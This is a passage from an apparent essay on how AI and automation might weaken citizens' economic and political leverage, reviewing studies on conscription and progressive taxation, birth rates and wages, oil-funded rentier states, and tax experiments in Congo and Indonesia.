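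The history of Black Americans poses another problem for the model, because it shows that the vote is a lasting reward only if the people who granted it cannot take it back. Republicans argued that Black men had earned the vote by fighting for the Union in the Civil War, and in 1869 Congress passed the constitutional amendment that gave it to them. Southern states then kept most of them from voting for decades, partly through primary elections open only to white people. The Supreme Court banned those primaries in 1944, during another mass war.

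### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Military service may have affected what voters could get as well as who could vote. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compiles top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Mass mobilisation for war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote did not raise it noticeably. Their earlier study, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found the same contrast for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000.

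They think the reason was fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, people could argue that it should take money from the rich, many of whom stayed at home and profited. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions demanded "conscription of wealth", and ministers introduced an income tax in July. In Britain, someone with an income of £100 paid 5.4 per cent of it in tax in 1913 and 9.9 per cent in 1918. For someone with an income of £10,000, the share rose from 8 to 42.5 per cent.

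Votes may still have mattered when combined with military service. In one version of Scheve and Stasavage's analysis, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in other countries. A second version shows a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

Governments also needed the money, and taxing the rich may have been the easiest way to repay war debts. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt but lost very different numbers of men. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War and estimated death rates among conscripts in 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of conscripts who died, the left-wing vote share was 0.47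 percentage points higher in elections between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, which take a larger share from the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

This is good evidence that sacrifice changed politics, although Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too. It does not show that sacrifice always helps the poor. He cites research finding that places in Germany with more war deaths supported the extreme right more. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich resist higher taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. They find that, in up to 18 countries, mass war led to higher taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent them.

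Scheve and Stasavage argue that the case for compensation was no longer persuasive once the mass wars were over. A war fought mainly with machines would probably not make it persuasive again, because even if the war cost as much money as earlier ones, few families could say they had already sent a son to fight.

### Whether conscripts protect citizens from their rulers

Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Such refusals by soldiers can decide who governs, because nonviolent campaigns against repressive regimes often depend on whether the military defends the ruler (Cebul and Grewal 2022, *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*). Conscripts might seem the most likely to refuse, because they come from the same communities as the protesters and will soon return there.

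Margulies and Johnson (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, looked for this effect in more than 36,000 daily records of protests in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. They found no evidence that conscript armies were less violent, and governments with conscription were more likely to send soldiers against protesters. They found only weak evidence that soldiers used less violence where a larger share of the population served.

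Two related claims about conscription also have little support. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that it protects democracies from military coups. In *Drafting Restraint*, Margulies calls the evidence that it makes leaders more reluctant to use force abroad "at best inconclusive". Citizens therefore probably lose little protection when a professional army replaces a conscript one. But all of these studies compare one group of human soldiers with another. Professionals can still disobey an order, so citizens could lose much more protection if machines replaced both groups.

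### South Korea's missing recruits

South Korea faces a hostile neighbour and conscripts nearly all healthy young men, so its low birth rate directly shrinks its army. Its armed forces had about 690,000 members in the early 2000s, 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, according to the defence ministry. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30 per cent between 2019 and 2025, to about 230,000. The ministry considered its forces 50,000 troops short.

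Far fewer recruits will be available in the early 2040s, because only about 118,000 boys were born in 2023. Army conscripts serve for 18 months, so if every young man served, the country would have 345,000 conscripts today and about 177,000 when those boys turn 20. To keep 345,000, it would have to extend service to about 35 months, close to the 36 months it required in 1953.

South Korean conscripts' terms have improved as their numbers have fallen. A sergeant's monthly pay rose from about 216,000 won in 2017 to 1.5 million won in 2025. Scarcity was one reason. Another was that politicians competed for young men's votes by promising higher pay, so conscripts had some influence over their pay even though they could not lawfully refuse to serve.

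The government also hopes to need fewer soldiers. Its 2023 defence reform plan calls for units that combine soldiers with unmanned vehicles and AI. In 2025 the ministry announced that it would train conscripts in general to fly drones, much as they learn to fire a rifle. Such training makes each soldier more useful, as the delivery software did for the bakery's driver, whereas machines that guard the border without a crew would replace soldiers.

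### Drones and the demand for soldiers in Ukraine

Ukraine, short of young people and fighting a long war, conscripted older men but had to persuade younger ones to serve. In 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25, and it had already barred most men of military age from leaving the country. It did not conscript men aged 18 to 24, but in 2025 it offered them 1 million hryvnias, about $24,000, and other benefits for a year's service. This difference in treatment fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion, in which people get better terms when they can refuse.

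Many of the men Ukraine conscripted in practice refused to serve. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for about 2 million men who had avoided the draft. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024, but refusal on this scale still limits what a government can do.

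Ukrainian officials estimated in 2025 that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with flying and ground-based drones and no infantry. People still had to hold trenches, fly and repair most of the drones, and bring up supplies. Drones had reduced the number of soldiers needed for some tasks, but Ukraine was still short of recruits in early 2026.

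### What military service is worth in a professional army

Ticchi and Vindigni limit their theory to mass conscript armies, which many rich countries no longer have. Britain mobilised 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13 per cent of its population. Its regular forces today make up about 0.2 per cent of the population.

A country with a small volunteer army can fix a shortage of soldiers by raising pay. An extra £4,000 a year for 140,000 people costs £560 million, which a large, rich country can afford without changing how it governs. The same raise for 6.2 million people would cost nearly £25 billion. Onorato and colleagues trace a similar argument to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that states conscript very large armies because paying them market wages would require damaging taxes. When a state has too many soldiers to pay properly, it can reward them with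 political rights, which can cost less than higher wages.

Volunteers can bargain over their own pay and housing, but their service gives other citizens little leverage. Drone pilots and mechanics may be hard to replace, but there are few of them. Relying on volunteers may even make wars easier for the public to ignore. According to Peace Science Digest, much of the American public has arguably become insulated from the country's wars after more than forty years of a volunteer force.

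Some leverage remains because governments cannot be sure a small army will be enough. Lithuania decided to restore conscription in 2015 and Sweden in 2017, after Russia seized Crimea. A state that might have to call up its young people has some reason to keep them healthy and willing to fight. That reason will weaken if, as von Knebel expects, automation reduces the need for large numbers of soldiers.

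People have so far kept the vote after losing military leverage. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took voting rights away from the men it no longer called up. Top tax rates, however, fell in most rich countries in the late twentieth century, and Scheve and Stasavage attribute part of the fall to the end of mass wars. Taking away the vote is harder than cutting a tax rate in the next budget, because a government would have to defeat the people who still have the vote.

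## Statistical studies: birth rates, automation and pay since 1950

The period since 1950 is an intermediate case between the medieval labour shortages and an economy run by AI, because as births fell, employers could replace some workers with tractors, computers and, later, industrial robots. Economists can compare places with low and high birth rates to check whether a shortage of workers still raises pay under these conditions. They can learn much less about bargaining power this way, because official statistics cover wages in detail but rarely how much employers would have lost if workers had refused to work.

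*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison across countries and across local areas within the United States. It is the study of births and pay that the NBER summary describes.

### Births in 1950 and incomes in 2020

Birth rates and incomes affect each other, since people usually have fewer children as they grow richer. To get round this, Acemoglu and colleagues use the twenty-year delay between birth and work. They asked how well countries' birth rates in 1950 predicted growth between 1970 and 2020:

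growth in income per adult = constant + β × births per 100 people in 1950 + adjustments

Income per adult here means GDP (the value of everything a country produces) divided by the number of people aged 20 to 70. The adjustments account for each country's income per adult in 1970 and its numbers of adults aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70 that year. The sample includes countries with more than a million people, but excludes tax havens such as Ireland and countries in crisis such as Syria.

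The estimate of β is −0.268, which means that a country with one birth fewer per 100 people in 1950 had a GDP per working-age adult about 27 per cent higher in 2020 than an otherwise similar country. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 0.113, so the true figure is probably between about 5 and 49 per cent. The main table, which covers 107 countries, gives a slightly lower estimate of 23 per cent.

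The American birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below Mexico's. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that this gap explains about three-quarters of the difference in the two countries' growth over the next half-century of working life. That is a large share to attribute to birth rates, given how much else differed between the countries.

The timing fits their explanation. Countries with fewer births did not grow unusually fast before the smaller generation reached working age. They pulled ahead afterwards, by about 22 per cent after 20 years and 29 per cent after 40.

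### Whether total output fell

On the island without machines, a smaller workforce earned more per head but produced less in total. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign of this fall in output (the estimated coefficient for total GDP is −0.006, with a standard error of 0.130). They infer that something made up for the missing workers and think it was labour-saving technology.

The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that they failed to detect a fall, which is different from showing that there was none. The arithmetic bears him out. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 25 per cent less GDP to 26 per cent more. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that one birth fewer per 100 people shrinks the working-age population by about 16 per cent after fifty years. With workers receiving about 60 per cent of national income, the direct loss of output is:

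0.6 × 16 per cent = 9.6 per cent

A loss of that size is well within the range, so we can't tell from the headline estimate whether technology made up for the missing workers or had no effect.

Some of their other estimates are more precise. When they split the half-century into two 25-year periods, one fewer birth was associated with a total GDP about 13 per cent higher (standard error 6). Adjusting for world region reduced the gain to 7 per cent (standard error 7). Either figure makes a loss of nearly 10 per cent unlikely. The evidence that total output held up is therefore decent, but it comes from the 25-year comparisons, not the fifty-year one that most people quote.

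Smith also objects to the measure of income, GDP per working-age adult, which divides GDP by the number of people aged 20 to 70, whether or not they have a job. As more people pass 70, this measure can rise faster than income per head, which has to pay for everyone's food and housing.

### Wages in American commuting zones

Statistical adjustments cannot fully account for differences in language, law and history between countries, so Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis within the United States, using 722 commuting zones, areas in which most residents both live and work. This also allowed them to use actual wages. They held the mix of ages, sexes, races and education levels at its 1990 proportions, so that average pay would not rise merely because a zone's workers had become older or better educated.

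In American towns with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940, weekly wages grew about 15 per cent more between 1960 and 2020. Total earnings did not detectably change, and the number of people in work was about 7 per cent lower fifty years after the drop in births. The effect on pay is smaller than across countries, mainly because low birth rates do not last as long in one town as in a whole country, so the workforce shrinks less.

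The table shows how both results change as the adjustments accumulate. Each figure is the approximate percentage gain from one fewer birth per 100 people, with the standard error in brackets.

| Adjustment added | Income per working-age adult, 107 countries, 1970–2020 | Weekly wages, 722 US commuting zones, 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 (11) | 15 (4) |
| Education | 17 (11) | 12 (3) |
| Urbanisation | 21 (11) | 15 (4) |
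| Region | 17 (12) | 13 (3) |
| All together | 4 (12) | 7 (2) |

For commuting zones, the last row also allows for how many people worked in manufacturing and farming.

The country result almost disappears when every adjustment is included. Acemoglu and colleagues say that so many adjustments leave too little variation to estimate anything, which is a fair point with 107 countries. But Smith argues that if the differences economists can measure explain most of the effect, the ones they cannot measure may explain the rest. He names political institutions, which Acemoglu has long called the main cause of prosperity. The American result shrinks by half but does not disappear.

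### Talent that moved

Smith objects that migration could explain the American result. Coastal cities such as Boston and San Francisco had few births in 1940 and fast wage growth later. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute that growth to automation by employers who were short of young workers. Smith thinks it more likely that after 1970 talented people moved from places like Gary, Indiana, to places like Boston, and that software and biotech firms set up where they went. Controlling for education doesn't settle which explanation is right, because two graduates with the same degree can differ greatly in skill.

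One of the study's own results gives his objection some support. When every commuting zone counts equally, the wage gain drops from 15 per cent to 5, so most of the effect comes from big cities, where talent also gathered.

Another result counts against this explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues compared each area with its own earlier trend and found that wage growth sped up most in places where births had fallen most two decades before, between 1940 and 1970. The gain was about 9 per cent for each one-birth fall, with a standard error of 2. A city that was always going to grow faster than Gary would not produce this pattern, though a city that began to draw talent only after 1970 might. When they also let areas with different industries follow different trends, the estimate fell to 2 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With the same adjustment for industry, the less demanding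 comparison, which leaves out each area's own trend, still showed a gain of 7 per cent.

Smith also questions the mechanism itself, because people buy things as well as make them. A town with fewer children has fewer customers, and a firm with fewer customers has less reason to invest in machines. He cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, which found that drug companies invent more for growing markets.

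### Patents, productivity and robots

If a shortage of young workers leads firms to invent and buy labour-saving technology, it should affect more than pay. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, over 25 years, one fewer birth per 100 people was associated with a high-tech share of exports about 12 percentage points higher. In commuting zones, they found that workers moved from industries that spend most of their income on wages to industries that spend heavily on research.

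They also sorted patents granted in the United States by type. The share for computing and information technology was clearly higher, by about 10 points, in countries with one birth fewer. The share for automation, which they identified by matching the text of patents to descriptions of jobs, was 7 points higher with a standard error of 9, so the evidence is weakest for the patents that most directly concern replacing people. Smith, as well as Acemoglu and colleagues, also points out that patents are a poor guide to where firms use a machine, since a company can patent a robot in Boston and install it in Gary.

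The productivity figures fit better. One fewer birth was associated with about 15 per cent higher total factor productivity (the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and equipment) after 30 years. That is more than the 9.6 per cent needed to make up for the missing workers. But economists calculate total factor productivity as the growth left over after counting labour and equipment, so better management or less corruption can raise it just as robots can. Figures for 60 American industries point in the same direction but are too imprecise to add much support.

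Other explanations for the higher pay were weaker. Smaller families might let parents and schools spend more on each child, and areas with fewer births did end up with about 2 percentage points more graduates. Since graduates earn roughly 75 per cent more than other workers, this would raise average pay by only 1.5 per cent. Lower birth rates were also not associated with more women working.

In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) assessed the study by Acemoglu and colleagues for the Science Media Center Germany, which collects experts' comments for journalists. They disagreed about how convincing the historical analysis was and doubted that it applies to today's ageing countries, but on the strength of the study they accepted that low birth rates need not cause economic losses. Klaus Prettner, a macroeconomist in Vienna,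 praised the method and added that earlier studies had found several ways in which economies make up for falling births, including better education and more people in work. Acemoglu and colleagues found little support for these two.

The most direct evidence about machines comes from an older paper, *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022), which found that ageing countries adopted robots and other automation faster, as did ageing commuting zones within the United States. The effect was especially strong in industries that employ many young and middle-aged people. We would expect this pattern if employers buy robots to do physical work for which they can no longer find young recruits. It is harder to explain by talented people moving to cities such as Boston.

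### Deaths in two world wars

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. Acemoglu and colleagues used the Second World War to separate the two effects. Military deaths were mostly of young men, so they made the surviving population older, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages and mainly made it smaller.

One study of 31 countries compared war deaths, as a share of the 1935 population, with GDP per head in 1985. GDP per head was about 9 per cent higher for each 1 per cent of the population that died in uniform. It was about 4 per cent lower for each 1 per cent that died as civilians, though that result could be due to chance. The study concludes that a shortage of young workers raises income, but a smaller population alone does not.

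The sample of 31 countries is small, and in the 18 with good data on age, the gain from military deaths is only half as large. The effect also becomes statistically clear only from 1985, when a soldier who died at 20 in 1944 would have been 61, and few employers can still have been short of workers because of the war deaths. Labour-saving methods from the 1950s might have brought benefits for decades, but Germany and Japan, which lost many soldiers, also rebuilt their economies with American help and under new constitutions, and this could explain some of the gain.

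Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these problems. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, *Escaping labor scarcity* (Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres, 2025) found that French regions with more military deaths in the First World War later produced more patents for labour-saving technology. Together with Tchaouchev's finding about British constituencies that lost many conscripts, this suggests that a war can strengthen the survivors' political claims while encouraging employers to manage with fewer workers.

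### Studies that find harm from ageing

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) reached a much gloomier result for American states. They found that a 10 per cent rise in the share of people aged 60 and over cut growth in GDP per head by about 5.5 per cent over a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this figure, but the effect was close to zero when they removed the adjustments for each state's industries. When they excluded Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

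Their criticism is sound, but it also applies to their own work. Maestas and colleagues' result depends on including certain adjustments, and the 107-country result depends on leaving some out, so anyone who dismisses one as fragile has the same reason to doubt the other.

Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that had already completed the move to long lives and small families, and found that those with older populations tended to have slower economic growth between 1990 and 2020. Judging by Acemoglu and colleagues' reconstruction, income per head grew about 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly where the ratio of people aged 50 to 79 to people aged 20 to 49 was 10 per cent higher. When Acemoglu and colleagues replaced the level of that ratio with its change over the period, the negative association disappeared.

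Which version is right depends on what young people contribute. Hayashi assumes that they do much of the research, so growth is slower for as long as there are few of them, and the level is the right thing to measure. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that young workers more often do manual jobs that machines can take over. On that view, a shortage of young workers changes the level of income, so changes in their numbers should be compared with changes in income. Statistics alone cannot show which view is right, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that their birth-rate result holds when they add Hayashi's measure, including among countries where families were already small.

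Official forecasters still expect a smaller workforce to reduce growth. According to the Bundesbank's *The impact of demographic change on labour supply and growth in Germany* (2026), the retirement of the baby boomers and the ageing of the remaining workforce are an important reason for Germany's weak growth prospects over the next ten years. This need not conflict with the gains that Acemoglu and colleagues find, which build up over decades. A country could lose output for ten years while its firms learn to operate with fewer workers.

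### Birth rates lower than any in the data

Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes at length, objects that the study includes no fertility rates close to today's lowest. The birth rates of 1950, and even those of 1980, come from countries whose populations were growing or would shrink slowly, and he doubts that a straight line fitted to them applies to countries with ultra-low fertility.

South Korea now has 0.46 births a year per 100 people, so its birth rate cannot fall by one birth per 100, the change described in the headline result. The effect of halving the birth rate might be more relevant, and Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that too. Over fifty years, halving the birth rate was associated with about 35 per cent higher income per adult, but the standard error was 24 percentage points, so the result could be chance. In the 25-year comparisons, the association was clear until they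 added all the adjustments.

They concede most of this, and warn in their conclusion that changes as fast as those ahead, particularly in China, lie outside the historical evidence. *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary from their research centre at MIT, notes that China's working-age population may fall from 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100, and that firms may respond differently in the age of AI.

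Where births are falling also matters. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) reports in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. A German carmaker that cannot find welders can order robots next month, but a small workshop in Colombia may lack the credit to do so.

### Pay without leverage

If Acemoglu and colleagues are right on every point, workers earned more where births had fallen, and total output was as high as it would have been with more people. The second finding is troubling for bargaining power, because if the working-age population is 16 per cent smaller and output is no lower, the missing people were not needed to maintain output. This would be a partial and much earlier case of what Restrepo predicts after AGI, when nobody would miss human workers.

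Strikes may still be powerful, because they give employers only a few weeks to adapt, whereas employers had twenty years' warning of each small generation and decades more to adjust. A rail company that has slowly learned to run its network with 16 per cent fewer staff may be more exposed to a walkout than before, because each signaller now controls more trains. That depends on whether the new equipment still needs an operator, which wage and GDP figures cannot show.

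The studies also do not show which workers gained. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automation takes over tasks that younger people used to do, and the benefits go to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers, whose own tasks are not automated. Their wage figures average over all age groups from 25 upwards, so a rise of 15 per cent could combine a large gain for 55-year-old managers with a small one for 25-year-old packers.

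This also helps resolve a contradiction that Smith thinks he has found. Acemoglu and Restrepo reported in 2017 that robots lower wages, and Smith argues that the new study's findings require automation to raise them. They do not strictly require this, because a shortage of workers can raise pay while the machines adopted in response reverse part of the rise, as in Acemoglu's numerical example from 2010. Statisticians record the combined effect.

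AI may compete even with the people who gained from earlier automation. One assumption of the model is that older workers do skilled work that machines make more valuable. This assumption suited robots, since a welding robot does not replace the engineer who plans the production line. An AI system that can plan the line would compete with the engineer as well, and most of the benefits would then go to whoever owns the system.

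The labour share comes closer to leverage than wages do, because it records how workers and owners divide what they produce. Acemoglu and colleagues use labour shares to calculate productivity but give no estimate of how births affect them. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times, which reported the figure in December, said that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (Autor and Kausik's 58.4 per cent for 2019 uses a different definition, so nobody should read the two as a fall of nearly nine points.)

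The record low in the labour share is consistent with workers losing leverage, but it could have other causes, such as the ageing of firms that Hopenhayn and colleagues describe. The share had also been falling for decades before capable AI systems became available.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

A scarcity of young workers seems to drive the older results, so it matters how young workers have fared since chatbots arrived. Three studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about whether AI has begun to hurt them.

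The most worrying figures come from the United States. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was putting people out of work on a large scale.

According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the total number employed has not discernibly fallen. The drop in hiring still matters for bargaining power, because a junior accountant's threat to leave is weaker when other firms stop offering permanent posts.

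Canadian figures give reason for caution about blaming AI for the fall in hiring of young people. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy usually hurts people new to the job market first, because employers find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to dismiss someone.

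None of these studies tests what happens when young workers are scarce and AI can do their jobs. Americans who were 22 to 25 in 2026 were born in the first years of the century, before US fertility fell far below replacement, so employers had no particular shortage of them. South Korea, where the number of 20-year-olds is shrinking, would be a better place to study the question. If starting pay there rises in nursing and construction but stalls in accounting and programming, scarcity still gives young people leverage, but only in jobs that AI cannot yet do.

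## Statistical studies and experiments: governments that do not depend on taxpayers

A few governments already need little work or tax from their citizens, because oil pays for most of what they do. If governments answer to the people who fund them, the citizens of these countries should have less say than citizens elsewhere. Social scientists have tested this by comparing countries with and without oil, and by choosing at random which people a government asks for tax. These tests are relevant to the intelligence curse because Drago and Laine expect AI income to affect governments much as oil income does.

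### How oil can protect a ruler

In economics, rent is income above what it costs to produce something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. The economist Mahdavy wrote the first modern study of the rentier state in 1970, mostly about Iran. Beblawi and Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. Beblawi defined a rentier state as one where rent provides most of the country's income, the rent comes from abroad, only a few people produce it, and the government receives most of it.

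A government with oil money can keep taxes low. People then have less reason to ask how it spends, and less to withhold if they dislike the answer:

share of the budget lost = share that comes from ordinary taxpayers × share of those taxes that people refuse to pay

If people refuse to pay a third of their taxes, a government that gets 90 per cent of its budget from those taxes loses 30 per cent of its budget, while one that gets 20 per cent from them loses less than 7 per cent.

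A ruler can also use the money to buy consent with ministry jobs, cheap petrol, or contracts for the families most able to cause trouble. He can spend it on repression too, by hiring more police and informers.

If low taxes do most of the harm, a government could become more accountable by taxing people again. But if the harm comes mainly from having money for favours and police, a new tax would change little as long as the oil income kept coming.

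Iran's government could manage without most people's taxes, but it still depended on the few workers who pumped the oil. In the autumn of 1978 oil workers joined the protests against the Shah, and their strike cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah left the country in January 1979.

### Whether oil hinders democracy

In the best-known early test, published in 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those that exported more oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He thought then that other minerals had a similar effect. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) argued more narrowly that the evidence is robust only for petroleum, and that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

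Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. A country with a weak government and few factories may depend on oil and also remain a dictatorship, even if oil does no political harm. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that, of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

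Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that this method lacks a control group. A child who takes a medicine that stunts growth still gets taller every year, so a doctor can detect the harm only by comparing the child with other children. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states moved further and faster. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross calculated how likely a country was to become a democracy in any one year:

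| Period | Oil income under $100 a head | Oil income over $100 a head | Oil income under $500 a head | Oil income over $500 a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no difference to how often countries became democracies. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers and almost five times the rate of the largest producers.

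Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

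This explanation fits the timing, but Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove it without better records of when each country took control. The estimated effect also depends heavily on the date they choose for the change. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. Even with the date most favourable to their argument, oil accounts for only about 0.3 per cent of the changes in democracy within countries since 1945, or perhaps 4.5 per cent among authoritarian oil producers.

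The table also shows that the gap for the smaller producers opened because their chance of becoming democratic hardly changed while other countries' chance doubled, as dictatorships fell in Latin America and eastern Europe. So the evidence that oil helped rulers survive a wave of democratisation is stronger than the evidence that it made countries less free than they had been.

### Whose money the government spends

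Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced, but rentier state theory is about the money its government receives. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, assembled better figures on government revenue, mostly for 1990 to 2010, and separated ordinary taxes from non-tax revenue, which comes mainly from natural resources.

An otherwise typical developing country under authoritarian rule had an estimated 4.2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year if non-tax revenue was 2 per cent of GDP. The chance fell to 1.6 per cent when non-tax revenue was 10 per cent of GDP, and to 0.44 per cent when it was 20 per cent. If these annual chances stayed constant, the country's chance of becoming a democracy within twenty years would be 58, 27 and 8 per cent respectively. The estimate for the 20 per cent case is imprecise.

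Prichard and colleagues examined whether existing democracies survive, which may matter more to readers in rich countries. They found that the mix of revenue mattered more than the amount of oil money alone. A democracy that got 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes had a 0.7 per cent chance of becoming an autocracy in a given year. For one that got 20 per cent from taxes, the chance was about 7 per cent, though the margin of error runs from zero to almost 19 per cent. The data include few democratic collapses, and none of the countries lost its tax base because machines had replaced its workers.

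The results also bear on which mechanism does the harm. More non-tax revenue went with less democracy in most of their tests. More tax revenue went with more democracy in some tests, had no clear effect in others, and occasionally went with less democracy. That pattern fits the explanations about favours and repression better than the one about low taxes. Prichard and colleagues suggest instead that the link between tax and democracy is more complicated. Part of the link also runs from democracy to tax, since countries that became more democratic tended to collect more tax later.

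In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), the published version of this work, Prichard, Salardi and Segal concluded that resource wealth works against democracy rather than just preserving whatever government is in place. They found that the effect builds up over a long time, and that oil has a larger effect than other minerals because governments are better at turning it into revenue. If AI income had the same slow effect, a country could grow dependent on it for years before its politics visibly changed.

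### A tax campaign in Congo

Country-level statistics cannot show how taxes affect citizens, because governments choose whom to tax. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, avoided this problem by working with a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 that government ran the first citywide property tax campaign in Kananga and randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first.

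Until then, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did. In the chosen neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house, and asked for the money on the spot. There, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Property tax came to provide just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue.

The government later invited residents to public meetings about taxes and spending, and gave them forms on which to assess its work. They had to go into the city centre to attend a meeting or hand in a form. In untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 per cent of those surveyed did at least one. The tax campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, or almost a third. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in fares and lost time. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visit, and the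 effect showed no sign of fading.

Participation was associated with being on the tax register, not with having paid. Weigel thinks bargaining best explains this, since someone who has not yet paid can offer to pay in return for better services. One resident complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" But bargaining cannot explain everything, because some people who had already paid also came, though they had nothing left to withhold that year. The campaign also convinced residents that the province had more money and wasted less of it, which may have made complaining seem more worthwhile.

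This is strong evidence that asking people for tax leads some of them to make demands of the government. It is weaker evidence that governments meet those demands, because Weigel measured what citizens did and not whether officials built the roads they asked for. The experiment also introduced a tax to people who had never paid one. In an economy run by AI, people who had paid tax all their lives would stop paying it, and they might still expect the government to listen to them.

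### Taxes and windfalls in Indonesia

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) directly compared taxes with windfalls, which are revenue a government receives without taxing the public. The experiment involved 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district that gets most of its revenue from central government transfers and from oil and gas. One randomly chosen group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls.

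In the tax group, 81 per cent wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76 per cent in the windfall group. Everyone also received a postcard to praise or criticise the district government. The tax made people 6 percentage points more likely to use the postcard for criticism, but no more likely to post it. About 78 per cent of each group did so, walking around ten minutes to a mailbox.

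Paler also gave half of each group accurate information about district spending. This raised interest in the budget by 7 percentage points in the windfall group and 8 points in the tax group, so information raised interest at least as much as the tax did. Journalists and auditors could make up for part of what citizens lose when they stop paying taxes, provided the government lets them publish. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a register of replication attempts, reports that researchers who reran the original code on the original data reproduced seven of the study's eight claims.

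People in the tax group were more likely to feel that the budget belonged to citizens. A government might try to create the same feeling about money from a mine or an AI company by telling people that it is theirs. Alvarado (2024) tried this in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, and found it easier to give people a sense of ownership over taxes than over windfalls. People who were barely aware of paying tax also felt less ownership of tax revenue.

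That last result suggests that the kind of tax matters. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that people put less pressure on the government over value-added tax, which shops include in their prices, because they notice it much less than a tax they pay directly. Suppose a nurse pays £6,000 a year in income tax and £3,000 in value-added tax. If AI companies took over the income tax bill, the nurse would still pay the £3,000 but might no longer think of it as a contribution.

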